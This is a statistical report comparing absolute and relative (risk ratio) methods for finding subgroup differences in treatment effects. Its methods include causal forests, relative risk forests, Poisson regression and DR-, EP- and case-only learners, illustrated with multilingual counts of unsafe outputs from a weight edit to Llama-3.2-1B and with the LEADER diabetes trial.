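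With all three languages in one node, the best single cut separates Indonesian from the other two. Chinese and Bengali stay together in a leaf with an ARR of 11.0 points, which is accurate for both. Their RRRs differ, but converting the leaf's results to a relative scale would not reveal this, because an evaluator can recalculate effects only for groups that the forest has separated. Unsafe responses in the leaf fall from 240 to 171, an RRR of 29%, which is not accurate for either language.

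The z statistics treat all the sets of responses as independent, because the published counts don't show which prompts changed label. Pairing the two runs within each language could raise the statistics to at most 0.13 and 3.5, so the contrast would remain. The z of 2.4 for Indonesian is still weak evidence, because the pair was picked afterwards from the 28 possible pairs of eight languages. Each tree in a forest would also have less data than this calculation uses. If each tree drew half the prompts and used half of those to choose splits, the expected z would fall to about 1.2, and many trees would miss the split.

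### The case for splitting on differences

The main defence of the causal forest is that it was built to estimate absolute effects, and a decision about whom to treat depends on the absolute amount of harm the treatment prevents. If a developer could apply the edit in only one of these languages, and each had the same number of harmful prompts, Indonesian would be the right choice, even though most of its advantage over Chinese came from a higher base rate.

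Some clinical guidance starts the analysis from base rates. According to *WATCH* (2024), a workflow for studying differences in treatment effects, an expert panel's PATH statement recommends that trialists first calculate a risk score for every patient and then test whether the treatment effect varies with that score. The reason given is that baseline risk may often be the most important predictor of the effect. Watson and Holmes add that results in percentage points are directly comparable with the trial's original result, whereas findings from a model on a transformed scale, such as log-odds, depend on the model's assumptions.

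This defence is sound when a developer is deciding where to apply a mitigation, but not when the developer wants to know where the edit itself works poorly. That requires singling out Bengali, which the forest would leave in the same leaf as Chinese. If the splits mostly track risk, the developer could also have found them by fitting an ordinary decision tree to the unedited model's outputs, without measuring any effect.

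The general method does not require a difference in rates. Athey and colleagues designed their framework for many kinds of quantity and stress that different questions can call for different splits, even within the same data. In their example, two scientists study different effects of the same medical treatment. Smoking habits might explain differences in its effect on long-term survival, while the hospital's size and location might explain differences in its effect on length of stay. Absolute and relative risk can likewise call for different splits, and Shirvaikar and colleagues modify the grf software so that its splits can target the risk ratio.

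## Splitting on the risk ratio with generalized linear models

A causal forest leaves Chinese and Bengali in one leaf because the weight edit removed almost the same number of unsafe responses in each. Shirvaikar and colleagues keep the forest's subsamples, honest trees and weights, but change how it chooses splits so that trees separate groups with different risk ratios. For every candidate split, their version fits a generalized linear model (GLM), a regression that applies a link function to the expected outcome and models the result as linear in the covariates.

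### The splitting rule

As before, Y is 1 if the output is harmful and W is 1 if the prompt ran with the mitigation. For each candidate split, let S be 0 for prompts on one side and 1 for prompts on the other. The algorithm fits this model to the prompts in the node:

log E[Y] = β0 + β1 × Z + β2 × W + β3 × S + β4 × SW

Z is each prompt's predicted log base risk. The coefficient β2 is the log risk ratio on the side where S is 0, and β3 accounts for any difference between the two sides' base rates that is not captured by Z. The interaction coefficient, β4, is the difference between the two sides' log risk ratios. The algorithm calculates a p-value for β4 at each candidate split, chooses the split with the smallest p-value, and repeats the search in each child node.

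If the mitigation has the same risk ratio on both sides, β4 is zero whatever the base rates are. The invented filter halved the risk in both groups, from 40% to 20% in group A and from 4% to 2% in group B, so this rule has no basis for separating them.

These p-values only rank the candidates. The smallest of several hundred p-values will often fall below 0.05 by chance, so a split is not evidence of a real difference.

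### How the link function sets the scale

The analyst can use the same formula for other measures by changing the link. With an identity link (no transformation), β4 is a difference between two ARRs, with the sign flipped. With a logit link, which uses log odds, it is the log of a ratio of odds ratios. With a log link, it is the log of a ratio of risk ratios.

The table applies all three links to Liang and colleagues' counts for Llama-3.2-1B, ignoring the signs of the z statistics.

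| Link | Usual model | Effect measure compared | z, Chinese and Bengali | z, Chinese and Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Linear regression | ARR | 0.07 | 2.4 |
| Logit | Logistic regression | Odds ratio | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Log | Poisson regression | Risk ratio | 2.3 | 0.6 |

The identity link favours the split between Chinese and Indonesian, as the causal forest does. The other two links favour the split between Chinese and Bengali, and the log link does so more clearly.

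Logistic regression is the most familiar model for a yes-or-no outcome, but Talbot, Mésidor and colleagues (2021) point out in *An Alternative Perspective on the Robust Poisson Method* that its odds ratio can change when an analyst adds a covariate that predicts the outcome, even if that covariate is unrelated to who received the treatment. Risk ratios do not have this problem, but a logit version of the forest could find different interactions depending on how well Z predicted harmful output.

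### The log-link fit by hand

Suppose a node contains only Chinese and Bengali prompts, and language is the only covariate. Z then has one value for each language, so it carries the same information as S and drops out. The remaining model has four coefficients for four rates, so it fits the rates exactly, and we can calculate the answer from the counts alone.

| | Chinese | Bengali | Indonesian |
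|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe before | 61 | 179 | 104 |
| Unsafe after | 27 | 144 | 38 |
| Log risk ratio | −0.815 | −0.218 | −1.007 |
| Poisson variance (1/before + 1/after) | 0.053 | 0.013 | 0.036 |

For Chinese and Bengali, the interaction is −0.218 minus −0.815, or 0.60, so the risk ratio in Bengali is 1.8 times the one in Chinese. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the two variances, 0.26, so z is 2.3 and the p-value is 0.02. For Chinese and Indonesian, the interaction is −0.19, the standard error is 0.30, z is −0.6 and the p-value is 0.52. Separating Chinese from Bengali therefore ranks higher under this rule, the opposite of the result under the difference criterion.

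The two rules also disagree when all three languages share a node. Separating Bengali from the other two gives a z of 3.9, compared with 3.1 for Indonesian and 1.5 for Chinese, so the log-link rule isolates Bengali, while the causal forest isolates Indonesian. In the remaining leaf, which combines Chinese and Indonesian, unsafe responses fall from 165 to 65. The leaf's RRR of 61% is close to those for Chinese (56%) and Indonesian (63%), but its ARR of 16 points is wrong for both languages, whose ARRs are 10.9 and 21.1 points. An evaluator who needs accurate ARRs should not take them from a forest that splits on risk ratios.

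The log link also makes the result depend on which outcome the evaluator codes as 1. If Y is 1 for a safe response, the same model compares safe-response ratios, and z is 0.7 for Chinese and Bengali but 1.2 for Chinese and Indonesian. Both values are small, but their order is reversed, so the rule would now select the same split as the causal forest. With the identity and logit links, recoding the outcome changes only the sign of β4.

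### Base risk, confounding and failed fits

Shirvaikar and colleagues use a single predicted risk, Z, in place of the individual covariates. Including every covariate would be simpler, but the regression may then fail to converge (settle on an answer) when a node has fewer observations than covariates, and the forest could not grow deep trees. They predict each patient's risk once, with a logistic regression, before growing the forest.

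The log of that risk suits the log link because, if a mitigation has a constant risk ratio, log p1 equals log p0 plus a constant. The model is then linear in log base risk, with a slope of 1. Any other form of the prediction would leave some of the variation in base rates unexplained.

Including Z also replaces part of the centering that a causal forest does. Centering Y itself would make some outcomes negative, which a Poisson model cannot use. Putting predicted risk on the right-hand side of the equation avoids this problem.

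The treatment is easier to center, and for non-randomized data the algorithm centers it the way a causal forest does. In an evaluation that runs every prompt in both arms, centering changes W to −0.5 or 0.5 and leaves the interaction term the same.

Some fits fail even with a single risk covariate, usually because a node contains few harmful outputs. When no candidate split produces a fit that converges, the node becomes a leaf.

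### From splits to risk ratios

The GLMs only choose the splits. To estimate the risk ratio for a prompt with covariates x, the forest uses the same leaf-sharing weights, α_i(x), as a causal forest:

τ̂_RR(x) = (weighted harmful-output rate with the mitigation) / (weighted harmful-output rate without it)

Suppose half the trees put Bengali in its own leaf and half group it with Chinese. For a Bengali prompt, the Bengali responses get three-quarters of the weight and the Chinese ones a quarter. The weighted rates are 36.7% with the edit and 47.8% without it, a ratio of 0.77. The true ratio in the Bengali data is 0.80, so the trees that group the two languages pull the estimate towards the Chinese ratio of 0.44. The forest calculates the ratio only once, after combining all the trees, so a leaf with no harmful outputs in its control arm does not cause division by zero.

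The next step is an omnibus test, which checks whether the predicted ratios contain any information about who benefits more. The grf software already has such a test for differences in rates. It regresses the centered outcome on two terms, the forest's average predicted effect and each observation's deviation from that average, both multiplied by the centered treatment. A slope near 1 on the second term means the predicted differences in effect between observations are about the right size.

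Shirvaikar and colleagues adapt this to risk ratios. They grow the forest on one part of the data, predict τ̂_RR for each patient in the rest, and compare two Poisson models there:

- Y on X and W
- Y on X, W and W × log τ̂_RR

The extra term multiplies each treated patient's expected risk by the predicted ratio and leaves control patients' expected risk unchanged. Since W already accounts for the average effect, the second model can fit significantly better only if the *variation* in the predicted ratios is informative. An earlier version of the paper added log τ̂_RR without multiplying it by W. That term could have captured differences in base rates that X missed, so the revision is an improvement.

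A significant test result doesn't show which groups differ. The test also uses the same Poisson model as the splits, which is an odd choice for a binary outcome.

### Poisson regression for a yes-or-no outcome

A Poisson distribution describes counts that can be 0, 1, 2 or more, while a yes-or-no outcome can only be 0 or 1. Log-binomial regression would be the natural model for risk ratios, because it combines a log link with the correct distribution for this kind of outcome. However, it often fails to converge, because the algorithm has to keep every fitted probability at or below 1.

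In *A Modified Poisson Regression Approach to Prospective Studies with Binary Data*, Zou (2004) fitted a binomial model to data from 172 diabetic patients and got no estimate until he had tried a variety of starting values. Doing that by hand is not feasible in a forest, which fits thousands of models.

Poisson regression converges more reliably and still estimates the risk ratio correctly. Talbot and colleagues show that its estimating equations are valid for any outcome whose average follows the log-linear formula, even if the outcome does not have a Poisson distribution. The formula can still be wrong, and they argue that it must be if a covariate has no upper or lower limit, because a straight line on the log scale eventually predicts a probability above 1. In the forest, S and W take only two values each, so this could happen mainly with Z. Fitted probabilities above 1 matter less here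 than in a prediction model, because the forest takes its final ratios from the weighted rates.

Shirvaikar and colleagues acknowledge that log-binomial regression is technically more accurate than Poisson regression, but cite evidence that the two perform similarly. One of the papers they cite is more favourable to Poisson regression. In *Comparing performance between log-binomial and robust Poisson regression models*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2018) simulated data in which the log link was wrong and found that the log-binomial estimates were biased.

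The main problem with the Poisson model is its standard errors. The model assumes that the variance of the outcome equals its mean, p, but a yes-or-no outcome has variance p(1 − p), so the assumed variance is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − p). This makes little difference for English prompts before the edit, where the factor is 1.02, but the factor is 2.3 for Bengali prompts.

If all four rates in a split are about p, the Poisson z is the correct z multiplied by the square root of 1 − p:

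| Harmful-output rate | Poisson z as a share of the correct z | Correct z needed for a Poisson z of 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 2.0 |
| 20% | 89% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 71% | 2.8 |
| 80% | 45% | 4.4 |

Zou's remedy, modified Poisson regression, keeps the estimates but replaces the standard errors with robust (sandwich) ones, which use the variation observed in the data. For a simple comparison of two groups, the variance of the log risk ratio falls from 1/a + 1/c to 1/a + 1/c − 1/n1 − 1/n0, where a and c are the numbers of events and n1 and n0 are the group sizes. In Zou's simulations, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 98% to 99% of the time with ordinary Poisson regression and 94.4% to 96.5% of the time with robust errors. Talbot and colleagues counted 203 Medline hits for the method among papers from 2020, up from 75 for 2015.

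With robust errors, the z for Chinese and Bengali rises from 2.3 to 2.6 and the z for Chinese and Indonesian moves only from −0.64 to −0.69, so the preferred split stays the same. In other cases the correction changes the ranking. The edit's risk ratio was 0.54 in Japanese and 0.80 in Bengali, the two languages with the highest base rates. This pair has a z of 2.2 under ordinary Poisson regression, which ranks it below Chinese and Bengali, but a z of 2.9 with robust errors, which ranks it above. The original rule therefore undervalues differences between high-risk groups, which may be the most important ones to find in a safety evaluation.

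Robust errors tend to be too small in small samples, as *Risk Ratio regression* (2022) warns. Zou found them reliable with 100 patients in total but did not test smaller samples, and nodes deep in a tree can be smaller. A rule that always picks the smallest p-value would then favour the splits whose standard errors happened to be most understated. One compromise would be to use robust errors only in large nodes, near the top of each tree.

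Both kinds of error, as calculated here, also ignore the pairing of prompts across the two runs. Accounting for the pairing could raise the z statistics to as much as 4.0 for Chinese and Bengali and 1.0 for Chinese and Indonesian. *Performance of the modified Poisson regression approach* reports simulations in which the modified method generally worked well on such clustered data. The analysis has to account for the clustering, and the simulations did so with generalized estimating equations, a technique for correlated observations.

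### What the smallest p-value rewards

A p-value combines the size of a difference with the amount of data behind it. For the Poisson model without Z, the combination has a simple form. Let e be (before × after) / (before + after) for the harmful outputs on one side of the split. Then:

z² = β4² × (e1 × e2) / (e1 + e2)

This resembles the causal forest's score, except that the size term counts harmful outputs instead of prompts. Chinese and Bengali each have 313 prompts, but e is 19 for Chinese and 80 for Bengali, so the Chinese responses account for four-fifths of the uncertainty in the interaction.

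Base rates therefore still determine how easily the forest finds a real difference in risk ratios, though they no longer create differences where the ratios are equal. A group with a 4% base rate needs ten times as many prompts as one with a 40% base rate to provide the same amount of information. The Poisson model's inflated variance partly offsets the advantage this gives high-risk groups, but only by making their p-values wrong.

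The p-value also depends on how evenly a split divides the prompts. If harmful outputs are spread evenly, an even split between groups whose risk ratios differ by a factor of 1.4 will have a smaller p-value than a split that isolates 5% of the prompts with a risk ratio twice as high as the rest. The total amount of data matters too. With 5,000 prompts per language and the same rates, the modest difference between Chinese and Indonesian would have a z of 2.6, higher than the z for Chinese and Bengali with 313 prompts per language. A developer looking for the worst failures would want to see the estimated ratios alongside the p-values.

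Very large differences between subgroups can go undetected when counts are small. Zou reanalyses a trial of a haemoglobin solution for trauma patients, in which the treated patients died more often. The solution multiplied the risk of death by 1.5 in high-risk patients (6 of 10 died in the control group and 12 of 13 in the treated group) and by 4.6 in medium-risk patients (1 of 12 and 5 of 13). The absolute increases were almost the same, at 32 and 30 percentage points, so this is another case of masking. But the Poisson z for the threefold difference in risk ratios is only 0.9, and the single death among medium-risk controls contributes more than two-thirds of the variance.

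A count of zero causes a worse problem, because the log of zero is not finite, and the edit removed all six unsafe responses in English. Statistical software usually tests a coefficient by dividing its estimate by its standard error. Here the estimate of β4 diverges and its standard error grows even faster, so the p-value ends up near 1 if the fit converges at all. An exact test on the English and Bengali counts gives a p-value of about 0.04. The rule could therefore fail to identify the language in which the edit removed every unsafe response. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the model fits with and without the interaction, would avoid this problem.

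Covariates with many possible cut-points are also more likely to be chosen for a split. Prompt length can divide a node in hundreds of ways, each with its own chance of a small p-value, while a yes-or-no covariate can divide it in only one. Each cut needs its own fit, so a node with 1,000 prompts and nine continuous covariates could require almost 9,000 regressions. Shirvaikar and colleagues report that a forest of 2,000 trees took about 20 minutes on an ordinary laptop with 10,000 observations and nine covariates. They argue that run time is rarely a major concern in long clinical trials and that the work is easy to divide among processors.

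### Model-based forests

Model-based forests, an older method, also combine trees with GLMs but fit only one model per node. Dandl, Bender and Hothorn (2022), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation for Observational Data using Model-based Forests*, describe how they work. With a log link, the node's model is:

log E[Y] = μ + τW

Here μ is the log base rate and τ is the log risk ratio. The algorithm then calculates a score for each observation, which shows how far that observation would pull μ and τ from their estimates. If the scores vary systematically with a covariate, one set of parameters does not fit the whole node. A permutation test, which compares the real pattern with randomly shuffled ones, gives each covariate a p-value. The algorithm picks the covariate with the lowest p-value, then looks for the cut-point where the scores on the two sides differ most. Choosing the covariate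 first removes most of the advantage that covariates with many possible cut-points would otherwise have.

Unlike Shirvaikar and colleagues' rule, this test responds to changes in μ as well as τ. For the hypothetical filter, with equal numbers of prompts from each group, the node's model predicts 22% harmful output without the filter and 11% with it. Group A's rates are 18 and 9 percentage points above those predictions, and group B's are below them by the same amounts. The algorithm would therefore separate the groups, even though the filter halves the rate in both.

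That may be acceptable if the aim is to estimate effects accurately. Once the tree has split prompts by base rate, those in the same leaf have similar base rates, so any remaining differences in effect mostly show up on both the absolute and relative scales. However, the tree uses up data on splits unrelated to the mitigation's relative effect, and a list of its most-used covariates would mix prognostic ones with predictive ones.

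*What Makes Forest-Based Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators Work?* provides some evidence for splitting on both. It tested a hybrid that centered the data and then split only on the treatment effect. The hybrid did worse than ordinary model-based forests, even when the data were confounded. But the simulations measured errors in absolute effects on a continuous outcome, so they do not show whether splitting on both is also better for finding differences in risk ratios.

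Dandl and colleagues also adapt model-based forests to non-randomized data, in a way that can remove base rates on the log scale. They center the treatment and add a predicted value to the model as an offset, a term with a fixed coefficient of 1. When every prompt runs in both arms, the offset is the average of the two predicted *log* rates, not the log of the average rate. It corresponds to a rate of 28.3% for group A, the geometric mean of 40% and 20%, and 2.83% for group B. The model can then reproduce all four rates exactly with a single risk ratio of 0.5, so splitting the groups would not improve the fit. Unlike centering in a causal forest, this offset removes the base rates completely when the risk ratio is constant.

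The offset depends on good predictions of the rate in each arm, but yes-or-no outcomes provide little information for predicting it. In simulations with logistic models, Dandl and colleagues compared this version with one that had no offset or centering. The mean squared error of this version was between 53% and 70% lower when confounding was strong and the treatment effect was constant. In the other three settings, it ranged from 10% lower to 17% higher.

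## How well ratio-based methods find real differences

Shirvaikar and colleagues tested whether a forest that splits on risk ratios can find real subgroup differences in noisy data. They compared their relative risk forest with the standard causal forest on simulated data and on a large diabetes trial. Other statisticians have developed ways to estimate risk ratios without a special forest, and their simulations help explain when any ratio-based method will struggle.

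### Simulated trials with known effects

Each simulated dataset has three covariates that only predict the outcome (the X covariates) and four that change the risk ratio (C1 to C4). Shirvaikar and colleagues drew 100 datasets for each setting, grew forests of 500 trees on 80% of the patients and ran the omnibus test on the other 20%. Some of the covariates influenced who received the treatment in the observational datasets, but not in the randomized ones.

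The risk for a patient with covariates C1 to C4 is μ, where W is 1 for treated patients:

log μ = −2 + 0.3 × C1 + 0.4 × sin(C4) + W × [−0.2 + ρ × (C1 + C2 + 1[C3 > 0] + C4²)]

The parameter ρ controls the heterogeneity. When ρ is 0, the risk ratio is 0.82 for all values of C1 to C4. When ρ is 0.25, the ratio ranges from 0.82 to about 1.7, so the treatment helps some patients and harms others. C4 is usually close to zero, so its square adds little.

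This model favours a ratio-based method because the model uses the same log link as the relative risk forest's splitting rule. The simulations can therefore show how much the forest gains when effects follow the ratio scale, but not how much it loses when a treatment lowers everyone's risk by the same number of percentage points.

The table gives the percentage of datasets in which the omnibus test had a p-value below 0.05.

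| ρ | Patients | Standard, randomized | Relative, randomized | Standard, observational | Relative, observational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 10,000 | 11 | 14 | 15 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 26 | 32 | 36 | 51 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 63 | 78 | 76 | 96 |
| 0.75 | 5,000 | 81 | 88 | 93 | 94 |

In the 12 settings with real heterogeneity, the relative risk forest detected it more often, by an average of 5.2 percentage points in randomized data and 10.3 points in observational data. The randomized average has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

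Some of the gain in power probably comes from a test that rejects more readily. With ρ at 0, the relative risk forest gave a significant result in 5.25% of randomized datasets and 6.75% of observational ones, compared with 3.75% in both for the standard forest. These rates are all close to the intended 5%, but the gap between the forests accounts for perhaps a third of the apparent gain. The same applies to variable importance, which measures how often and how early a forest splits on a covariate. In randomized data, the relative risk forest gave the four effect modifiers 5.5 points more importance than the standard forest did, but it already gave the same covariates 2.6 points more when they had no modifying effect.

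The model also has problems at both ends of the range. At ρ = 0.75, the formula gives about 7% of patients a risk of 142% if treated, so the simulation can't have followed it exactly. At ρ = 0, the risk ratio may still vary with the three X covariates, because the simulation links them to the outcome through copulas (functions that tie variables together), which don't generally keep the ratio constant. A few of the "false" positives could therefore be real differences.

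### Liraglutide and heart failure

The LEADER trial tested liraglutide in 9,340 patients with type 2 diabetes. Over a median of 3.8 years, 13.0% of treated patients and 14.9% of controls had a major adverse cardiovascular event (MACE), the trial's primary outcome. That is an ARR of 1.9 points and an RRR of 13%.

Shirvaikar and colleagues analysed the 8,750 patients with complete data on 70 covariates. From 30 recorded outcomes, they picked the five whose predicted risk varied most between patients, because a ratio-based method should have the greatest advantage there. The predicted risk of MACE, for example, ranged from 1.2% to 62.4%. They did not use the treatment effects to pick the outcomes, so the selection should not bias the tests.

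| Outcome | Standard forest, p-value | Relative risk forest, p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded MACE | 0.724 | 0.082 |
| Heart failure or death | 0.921 | 0.027 |
| Microvascular event | 0.904 | 0.512 |
| Kidney disease event | 0.238 | 0.072 |
| MACE | 0.163 | 0.908 |

The relative risk forest found a significant result for heart failure or death, but the standard forest did not. For the primary outcome, the standard forest had the lower p-value, though neither forest's result was close to significant.

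The p-value of 0.027 is not significant after correction for five outcomes, since the Bonferroni method multiplies it by five to give 0.135. If the risk ratio were the same for every patient and the outcomes were independent, the smallest of five p-values would be 0.027 or lower about 13% of the time. Bonferroni is somewhat too strict here because the outcomes overlap, and one death can count towards several of them. But the overlap also means that having three of the five p-values below 0.1 is weaker evidence than it would be if the outcomes were independent.

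The 0.027 is probably too low even before this correction. In LEADER, Shirvaikar and colleagues divided the patients into five folds, predicted the risk ratios in each fold with a forest trained on the other four, and ran one test on all the predictions together. Patients in different folds therefore helped to train the forests that made each other's predictions. If there is no real heterogeneity, the forests learn only noise, and this sharing makes the results from different folds depend on each other, although the usual test assumes they are independent.

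Wager (2024), in *Sequential Validation of Treatment Heterogeneity*, tested causal forests using five folds and 1,000 simulated patients whose treatment effects were all the same. A test that pooled the folds as if they were independent falsely found heterogeneity 9.7% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Wager's alternative, which tests each fold with a forest trained only on earlier folds, lowered that rate to 5.2%. However, it also detected real heterogeneity less often (66% of the time, against 83% for the pooled test).

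In *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests*, He and Yan (2026) found a false-positive rate of 13.5% for a close relative of the omnibus test, using five folds and a simple model with one covariate. They also show that when a linear model with many covariates ranks the patients, the usual standard error can be as little as 78% of the correct one. If the standard error were that much too small in LEADER, the correct p-value would be about 0.08 instead of 0.027. Both papers study differences in rates, so their results are only a rough guide to a test of risk ratios. The Poisson model also has the opposite effect because it inflates standard errors, though only by about 7% at event rates like that of MACE.

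The forest's simulation results are another reason for doubt. The forest predicted a risk ratio below 0.815 for a tenth of the LEADER patients and above 1 for 7.6% of them. This spread is narrower than in the simulated setting with the weakest real heterogeneity, where the forest got a significant result in only about 15% of randomized datasets of similar size. The comparison is imperfect, because forests tend to pull predictions towards the average and the LEADER test used all the patients instead of a fifth of them. Still, when a study has little chance of detecting a real difference, a larger share of its significant results will be false. Shirvaikar and colleagues report no replication in a second trial, so the finding for heart failure or death is best treated as a hypothesis to test in one.

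### From kidney function to white blood cells

Covariate importance differed between the two forests. White blood cell count accounted for 3.4% of total importance in the standard forest and 14.6% in the relative risk forest, and platelet count's share rose from 3.2% to 8.0%. The combined share of two kidney function measures fell from 8.4% to 4.0%, and age's share fell from 4.5% to 2.8%. Shirvaikar and colleagues suggest that immune or inflammatory activity drives the relative effect of liraglutide, and that an absolute scale may overstate the role of kidney function.

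The shift fits the theory that a difference-based forest should favour prognostic covariates such as kidney function and age. But a forest assigns importance even when it splits on noise, and the standard forest's p-value of 0.921 is no evidence that its splits reflected anything more. The 8.4% importance it assigned to kidney function is therefore weak evidence that the treatment effect varies with kidney function on any scale.

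Importance also doesn't show who benefits. The tenth of patients with the greatest predicted benefit had higher blood pressure than the reference group (147 against 135) and higher cholesterol, and fewer of them were men (39% against 66%). White blood cell count was not among the five covariates that differed most in this group, or in the group with predicted harm. The p-values for the listed differences are all below 10⁻²⁵, but they only describe how the forest sorted patients. Shirvaikar and colleagues don't report the observed event rates by treatment arm in each group, which would be more informative about the drug.

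The correlation between a patient's predicted risk and predicted risk ratio was only −0.05, which suggests that the forest did more than track base rates.

### Dividing one predicted rate by another

The simplest alternative to a relative risk forest is a plug-in estimate. An analyst predicts the rate of harmful output with and without the mitigation and divides one by the other. An S-learner predicts both rates with a single model that includes the mitigation as a covariate, while a T-learner fits a separate model for each arm.

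van der Laan, Carone and Luedtke (2024), in *Combining T-learner and DR-learning*, point out that the two rates can be much harder to learn than the contrast between them. Harmful output might vary sharply with topic and jailbreak technique, for example, while a filter halves it everywhere. The errors in two complicated models would then look like variation in a ratio that is really constant.

Small base rates make these errors worse. The invented filter lowers the rate from 40% to 20% in group A and from 4% to 2% in group B, so both groups have a risk ratio of 0.50. If the model underestimates the base rate by 2 points in each group, the estimated ratio is 0.53 in group A but 1.00 in group B, where the filter appears to have no effect.

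Even the raw rates have this problem. Boughdiri, Josse and Scornet (2025), in *Quantifying Treatment Effects*, derive the variance of a risk ratio in a randomized trial. On the log scale, both rates appear in a denominator, so the variance grows as either of them approaches zero. With 500 prompts in each arm, the invented filter would have these 95% confidence intervals:

| | Group A (40% to 20%) | Group B (4% to 2%) |
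|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 0.41 to 0.61 | 0.24 to 1.06 |
| ARR | 14.5 to 25.5 points | −0.1 to 4.1 points |

The interval for the ARR is narrower in group B, but the interval for the risk ratio is about four times as wide. Risk ratio estimates are therefore least precise for the groups with the least harmful output.

### A correction for errors in the predicted rates

Ge and Díaz (2026), in *Orthogonal machine learning for conditional odds and risk ratios*, correct the plug-in estimate with the outcomes that the model failed to predict. They calculate a pseudo-outcome for every observation, which is a number whose average should equal the log risk ratio, and then use any machine-learning method to predict it from the covariates. In this report's notation, the pseudo-outcome is:

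φ = log(p̂1 / p̂0) + (W / ê) × (Y − p̂1) / p̂1 − ((1 − W) / (1 − ê)) × (Y − p̂0) / p̂0

The first term is the plug-in estimate. The second applies only to prompts that ran with the mitigation. It divides the gap between the actual outcome Y and the predicted rate by that rate, then by the estimated chance of treatment, ê, so that the treated prompts represent all prompts. The third term does the same for prompts without the mitigation, with a minus sign because p0 is in the denominator of the ratio.

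Suppose group B's true rates are 4% and 2% but the model predicts a base rate of 5%. The plug-in estimate is log(0.02 / 0.05), or −0.92, but the true value is −0.69. The third term adds an average of 0.20, which brings the estimate to −0.72 and removes nine-tenths of the error.

The correction works only if the predictions are already fairly good. If the model predicts a base rate of 1% for group B when the true rate is 4%, the plug-in estimate is 0.69, which is too high by 1.39. The correction subtracts 3, which makes the estimate too low by 1.61, a larger error than before.

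Statisticians call this type of estimator a DR-learner, for "doubly robust". When the target is a difference in rates, it has no bias if either the predicted rates or the treatment probabilities are right. Ge and Díaz show that when the target is a ratio, some error remains if the predicted rates are wrong, even if the treatment probabilities are exact. An evaluator who runs every prompt in both arms knows those probabilities, but would still have this error.

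The pseudo-outcomes also become extreme when harmful output is rare. The table shows them for the invented filter, assuming perfect predictions and a treatment probability of one half.

| Prompt | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| With the filter, harmful | 7.3 | 97.3 |
| With the filter, safe | −2.7 | −2.7 |
| Without the filter, harmful | −3.7 | −48.7 |
| Without the filter, safe | 1.3 | 1.3 |

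The average is −0.69 in both groups, as it should be. But among 100 group B observations, one more harmful output with the filter would raise the average by 1, which would multiply the estimated risk ratio by 2.7. In group A, the same change would raise the ratio by about 11%.

Ge and Díaz also test an R-learner, which uses the same pseudo-outcomes but gives less weight to observations whose treatment was nearly certain in advance. If every prompt runs in both arms, the weights are equal and the two learners are the same.

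### EP-learning

Van der Laan and colleagues' method, efficient plug-in (EP) learning, tries to keep the benefit of a correction without the extreme values. It starts from a loss function, a score that is lowest when θ equals the true log risk ratio:

Loss = (p1 + p0) × log(1 + exp(θ)) − p1 × θ

Minimizing this loss is equivalent to fitting a logistic regression with p1 / (p1 + p0) as the outcome and p1 + p0 as the weight. The usual correction would adjust p1 and p0 separately for each observation, which can make the weights negative. In a test with equal arms, any prompt that gives a safe output without the mitigation gets a weight of p̂1 − p̂0, which is negative whenever the mitigation appears to work. When an observation has a negative weight, fitting it worse lowers the loss. Van der Laan and colleagues also list several common R packages that do not accept negative weights.

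EP-learning adjusts the prediction models instead. It refits the predicted rates with a set of flexible functions of the covariates until the corrections roughly cancel out for every effect pattern the analyst wants to consider. The adjusted rates then go into the original loss, where the weights can't be negative and the outcome always lies between 0 and 1.

In van der Laan and colleagues' simulations, EP-learning outperformed T-learners, R-learners and DR-learners for both absolute and relative effects. In one example that estimated an absolute effect from 1,500 observations, its mean squared error was 0.002, compared with 0.005 for the T-learner and 0.012 for the DR-learner. Ge and Díaz note that EP-learning needs more computation and tuning, because the analyst has to choose the set of functions and its size.

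The weights also give groups with little harmful output little influence on the fit. With the rates from Liang and colleagues' weight edit to Llama-3.2-1B, a Bengali prompt would count 3.7 times as much as a Chinese one.

### Learning from harmful outputs alone

Fuchs and Kreiss (2026), in *Beyond Differences*, avoid predicting the rate of harmful output at all. Their Q-learner rests on an identity that follows from Bayes' rule:

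risk ratio = [q / (1 − q)] × [(1 − e) / e]

Here q is the share of harmful outputs that came from runs with the mitigation, and e is the share of all runs that had it. If every prompt runs in both arms, e is one half and the risk ratio is q / (1 − q). In Bengali, the model produced 144 harmful outputs with the weight edit and 179 without it, so q is 144 / 323, or 45%, and the risk ratio is 0.80. In Chinese, q is 27 / 88, or 31%, and the risk ratio is 0.44.

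An analyst can learn how the ratio varies by training a classifier on only the harmful outputs to predict which came from runs with the mitigation. Biostatisticians use this method and call it the "case-only estimator". It doesn't require detailed records of safe outputs, as long as the analyst knows the probability that a run used the mitigation.

It also makes tuning easier. An S-learner is usually tuned to predict the outcome well, and the treatment may contribute very little to that prediction. The tuned model can then predict harmful output accurately while ignoring differences in the treatment's effect. The case-only classifier predicts the treatment itself, so a better fit means a smaller error in the log risk ratio, as Fuchs and Kreiss show. This error gives more weight to the kinds of prompts that produce more harmful outputs.

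### Which estimators win, and when

Ge and Díaz compared their learners with plug-in estimates on 600 randomly generated data distributions. The flexible plug-in estimates came from SuperLearner, which combines logistic regression with several machine-learning models. The table gives the median, across distributions, of the mean squared error in the log risk ratio.

| Setting | SuperLearner (S-learner) | Logistic regression | DR-learner for the log ratio | DR-learner for each rate, then divide |
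|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, strong heterogeneity, 2,000 observations | 0.144 | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.174 |
| Simple, weak heterogeneity, 2,000 observations | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.094 | 0.081 |
| Complex, 200 observations | 0.214 | 0.252 | 0.647 | 0.725 |

SuperLearner did best or nearly best in all three settings. The DR-learners came close only with complex data, strong heterogeneity and 2,000 observations. With 200 observations, their errors were about three times as large as SuperLearner's. Ge and Díaz advise against the R-learner because its estimates vary too much from sample to sample. Even the best result in the first row, 0.144, corresponds to a typical error of a factor of about 1.5 in the risk ratio, which is not much smaller than the factor of 1.8 between Chinese and Bengali.

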